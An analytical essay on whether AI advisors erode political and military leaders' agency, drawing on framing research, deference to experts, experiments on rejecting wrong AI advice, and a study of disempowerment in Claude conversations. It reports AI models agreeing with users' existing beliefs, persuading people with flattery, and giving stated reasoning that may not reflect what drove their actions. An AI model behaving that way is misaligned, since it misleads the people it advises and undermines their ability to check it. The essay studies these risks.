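There is good evidence that framing affects people's choices. Wood and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. An advisor can also influence a choice by leaving out an option, as the models in Payne's war games did when they never chose a concession.

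Everyone who briefs a leader frames the options, and leaders still have agency, so framing alone doesn't remove it. Framing threatens a leader's agency mainly when nobody can check it. An AI advisor may be easier to question than a department, because staff can ask it to present the same choice as gains and then as losses, or to argue for its lowest-ranked option, and get an answer in minutes without offending anyone.

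Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can check an AI agent's work. They write that keeping a human in the loop solves little unless that person can independently inspect what the system is doing, and cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The natural reply is that leaders have never been able to check most of the work done for them, so they assess the people who did it.

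Even without AI, human planners can leave a leader with little more than nominal authority. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, to send the army east against Russia instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The Kaiser had full formal authority but no way to check this answer. The general who had run the army's railway section later argued in a book that the troops could have been sent east.

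The premise about speed is the easiest to overstate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to slow a problem down until tempers cool. A government that matches its rival's pace may lose that chance. Leaders also reject expert advice fairly often even when it hurts them politically, so political pressure to follow advice does not remove their ability to refuse it.

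This leaves a strong argument against relying on a single advisor in a fast crisis when nobody can check the advisor's work. Its conclusion still goes a little too far, because a leader in that position may have set the goals. The argument is much weaker when there is time to consult someone else, provided the leader can tell whom to believe.

### What makes it reasonable to defer to experts

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking a question through alone, even for someone who can't assess the expert's evidence. A layperson in that position needs evidence about the expert. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed several kinds, including the expert's track record, the agreement of other experts and any interests that might bias the advice. Government officials are also accountable for their advice, and may lose their jobs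 or face an inquiry if it is reckless.

Some philosophers extend the case for trusting human experts to machines. Wood and colleagues note that in 2024 Fritz published a general defence of deferring to AI decision-support systems under certain conditions. How much of the case for trusting human experts carries over depends on the kind of evidence.

Track records carry over best to AI advisors. An agency can ask one thousands of forecasting questions, more than any human expert would have the patience to answer, and score the results. But the record applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and only to questions people can score, which leaves out much of strategy.

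Experts who challenge each other's advice are harder to replace, because AI advisors from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A government can keep human experts to challenge the AI's advice, but only if it keeps paying them even when AI appears to do their work faster.

Accountability carries over least well from human experts to AI advisors. It gives experts a reason to be careful and gives the public someone to hold responsible. The developer of an AI system, or the official who bought it, can still take the blame, as the Paris appeal court's judgment against Airbus and Air France suggests, but the model itself has no career to lose. This may matter less than it seems, since the pilots in the false engine fire experiment were no more careful when researchers told them they would have to account for their performance.

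People can defer to others without giving up their agency. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could use this position to override the patient's wishes. Medical training and ethics exist partly to prevent that, and a patient whose doctor respects their wishes can defer without losing much agency.

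Deferring to an AI advisor works better for facts than for values. A minister who defers on how long a rival needs to mobilise gives up very little, but one who defers on whether peace is worth a concession hands over a judgment that voters expected a politician to make.

### An advisor that applies its user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that software could advise people on moral questions without replacing their values. They start from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin simply because they don't know what it is made of. The advisor they imagine would work like this:

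1. The user states some moral principles, or answers questions from which the software works them out.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those principles.
3. It ranks the options by how well they fit the principles.
4. The user decides whether to follow the advice.

The advice therefore always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu think such an advisor would enhance people's autonomy by helping them act more consistently on what they already value. Even advice that seemed wrong would be useful. A utilitarian whose advisor recommended giving away half their income might give a third instead, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding.

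This is a good answer to the claim that delegating analysis must reduce agency, and it suggests a better way to present strategic advice. In the mobilisation example, suppose there is a 3 percent chance that matching the rival provokes a war it hadn't planned. Matching then has an expected loss of 18.4. If *L* is how bad the minister thinks it would be to enter a war unprepared, waiting has an expected loss of:

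0.2 × *L*

The two are equal when the loss *L* is about 92, on a scale where entering a war prepared counts as 60. An advisor could report this figure and ask whether the minister would put *L* above or below it, which would leave the value judgement with the minister. If the advisor instead assumed a loss of 100 and recommended mobilising, it would be making that judgement itself.

The proposal is hard to apply to war. Giubilini and Savulescu would have moral experts build basic limits into the software, such as a ban on advice about killing, to stop people from using it for evil ends. They accept that the advisor would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing is justified. A defence ministry deals with those cases, so it would have to rewrite the limits. Whoever rewrote them would be setting some of the goals for every leader who used the system.

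Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that the advisor might even become a persuader, which fits poorly with their claim about autonomy. Because ministers act for other people, an advisor that perfectly applied a minister's private values could serve the minister's autonomy at the expense of the voters'.

### Whether people reject wrong advice

Both human experts and artificial moral advisors leave the user free to reject their advice. The value of this freedom depends on whether people use it when the advice is wrong.

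*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a baseline from before most experiments with language models. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) better than people alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of roughly three-quarters of unassisted people. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

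How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy and people managed 55 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, people were right 81 percent of the time, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

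If the pattern holds for strategy, leaders who veto an advisor that judges better than they do will tend to make decisions less accurate. The case for keeping the veto would then have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as the right of elected politicians to choose.

More recent experiments measured how often people reject bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested people on reasoning problems with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They call adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports results for 359 participants, and PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a later experiment that added a cash bonus and immediate feedback.

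Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the effect of an AI assistant's track record. In their third experiment, students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then received advice from a language model on five of them. On the first four, the model argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

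The table also includes *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which compared simple and detailed displays of AI advice, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Situation | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, reported by Futurism | People chose to consult the AI | 20% |
| Shaw and Nave, reported by PsyPost | Bonus and immediate feedback | 42%, compared with 20% without them |
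| Jones and colleagues | Feedback, after four right answers from the model | 33% |
| Jones and colleagues | Feedback, after four wrong answers | 79% |
| Jones and colleagues | No feedback, after four right answers | 62% |
| Jones and colleagues | No feedback, after four wrong answers | 52% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Simplest display | 44% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Most detailed display | 35% |
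| Chanda and colleagues | Doctors whose own first answer was right | 65% |

The rates aren't comparable across experiments because the tasks and the people differed, so the comparisons within each experiment are more useful. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who got feedback learned to distrust a model that was always wrong. Four wrong answers in a row made students without feedback no more sceptical (the gap between 62 and 52 percent could easily be chance). Leaders seldom get quick, clear feedback on strategic advice, so they are closer to the students who never learned the answers.

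The same experiment suggests that a persuasive argument makes bad advice harder to resist. Of the students who discussed the question with the model, 42 percent switched to its wrong answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a line stating that answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A cabinet might well be harder to mislead, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as it could and the students had nothing at stake.

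More information didn't fix the problem either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the detailed display made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Across all versions, people followed correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in about 64 percent of cases. They would have reached 75 percent by always following the AI.

Doctors did better in a study by Chanda and colleagues. The 46 participants, nearly all dermatologists or dermatology residents, answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers.

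Checking the model's answer against sources, which most people would recommend, led the doctors astray. When the model was wrong and they saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the doctors' ratings may partly reflect how convincing they already found the answer. Still, a minister's staff who check an advisor's sources should expect the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cites research in which few people looked at the evidence behind the links an AI system gave them.

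People can also reject too much AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues gave people consistently sound AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. Participants who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the session went on, apparently because weighing it against their own judgement was tiring. They kept accepting advice for longer when the system gave none on some of the decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which two of three hospital departments had stopped using the AI's input.

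Senior politicians and generals tend to consider themselves experts, so their authority may be less likely to become nominal than the figures for students suggest. But a leader who ignores an advisor out of fatigue gains little agency, because the ability to refuse advice helps mainly when refusals depend on whether the advice is wrong. In most of these experiments, refusals also depended on other things.

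People may also check an AI's actions too closely and its advice too little. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 students used an AI agent for everyday tasks. The students strongly wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email (4.65 out of 5), but allowed it much more freedom when it only gave advice. This makes sense when the advice is about a timetable, but a government that did the same would require approval for every order and pay little attention to the briefing that made the order seem necessary.

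### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens when people take their own problems to an AI system. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their values. This definition overlaps with two of the senses of agency, setting the goals and understanding the reasons.

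About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and severe risks to the user's values or actions were less common. Moderate or severe potential for any of these kinds of harm appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about society and culture, and under 1 percent of those about software.

When Claude's answers risked distorting a user's view of reality, they most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A leader who asks an AI advisor what a rival intends is asking much the same kind of question, and that answer can't be looked up either.

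Users gave such conversations above-average ratings, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. However, those who had acted against their values often expressed regret. So a minister's satisfaction with an advisor is poor evidence that the advice is sound.

The study mainly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. An AI model classified the conversations, and the ratings came only from users who chose to give them. Unlike a government, consumers asking about a partner also have no staff to challenge the answer. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often AI advice would mislead a government, but they make it harder to dismiss the danger as a product of artificial experiments.

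Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of agency only when people need that skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. People who can no longer navigate by the stars, but have satellite navigation, are just as able to go where they want. A government probably does need the skill of strategic analysis, since it is largely a way of seeing the situation accurately.

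### Comparisons other than the autopilot

An AI advisor is more like a flight director than an autopilot, because a leader can sign every order as habitually as a pilot follows the guidance bars. But pilots normally choose the target the flight director guides them to, and they can usually see within seconds whether the aircraft is responding as they intended. An AI advisor may influence which goal a leader chooses, and the results of the strategy may take years to appear.

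A doctor's diagnostic aid is a closer analogy to an AI advisor than an autopilot is. It interprets ambiguous evidence, the doctor remains answerable for the decision, and a modern aid gives its reasons in fluent text with sources. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues is therefore a better guide to how experienced officials might treat an AI advisor than most cockpit studies are. Medicine is still an easier setting than strategy, because doctors see many similar cases, they and their patients usually agree on the goal, and no opponent is trying to deceive the software. But Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, so medical feedback is less reliable than it looks.

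An AI advisor's work most closely resembles that of a military staff, which also proposes options for someone else to choose from. Armies have long relied on staffs without concluding that commanders have no agency, and this is the best precedent for defenders of AI advice. The same tradition also includes a warning from 1914, when the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east against Russia and Moltke told him that the deployment could not be changed.

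Comparing AI to a commander's staff works better for a system that ranks options than for one that counts vehicles in satellite images, which is more like an instrument. The main difference between a staff and a system that ranks options is how well the person in charge knows the advisor. A commander can ask a staff officer what the briefing left out, and may know from experience which officers exaggerate. Many commanders have also served on a staff and know how to pad a list of options so that only one looks sensible. Few ministers have a similar sense of how a language model produces its list.
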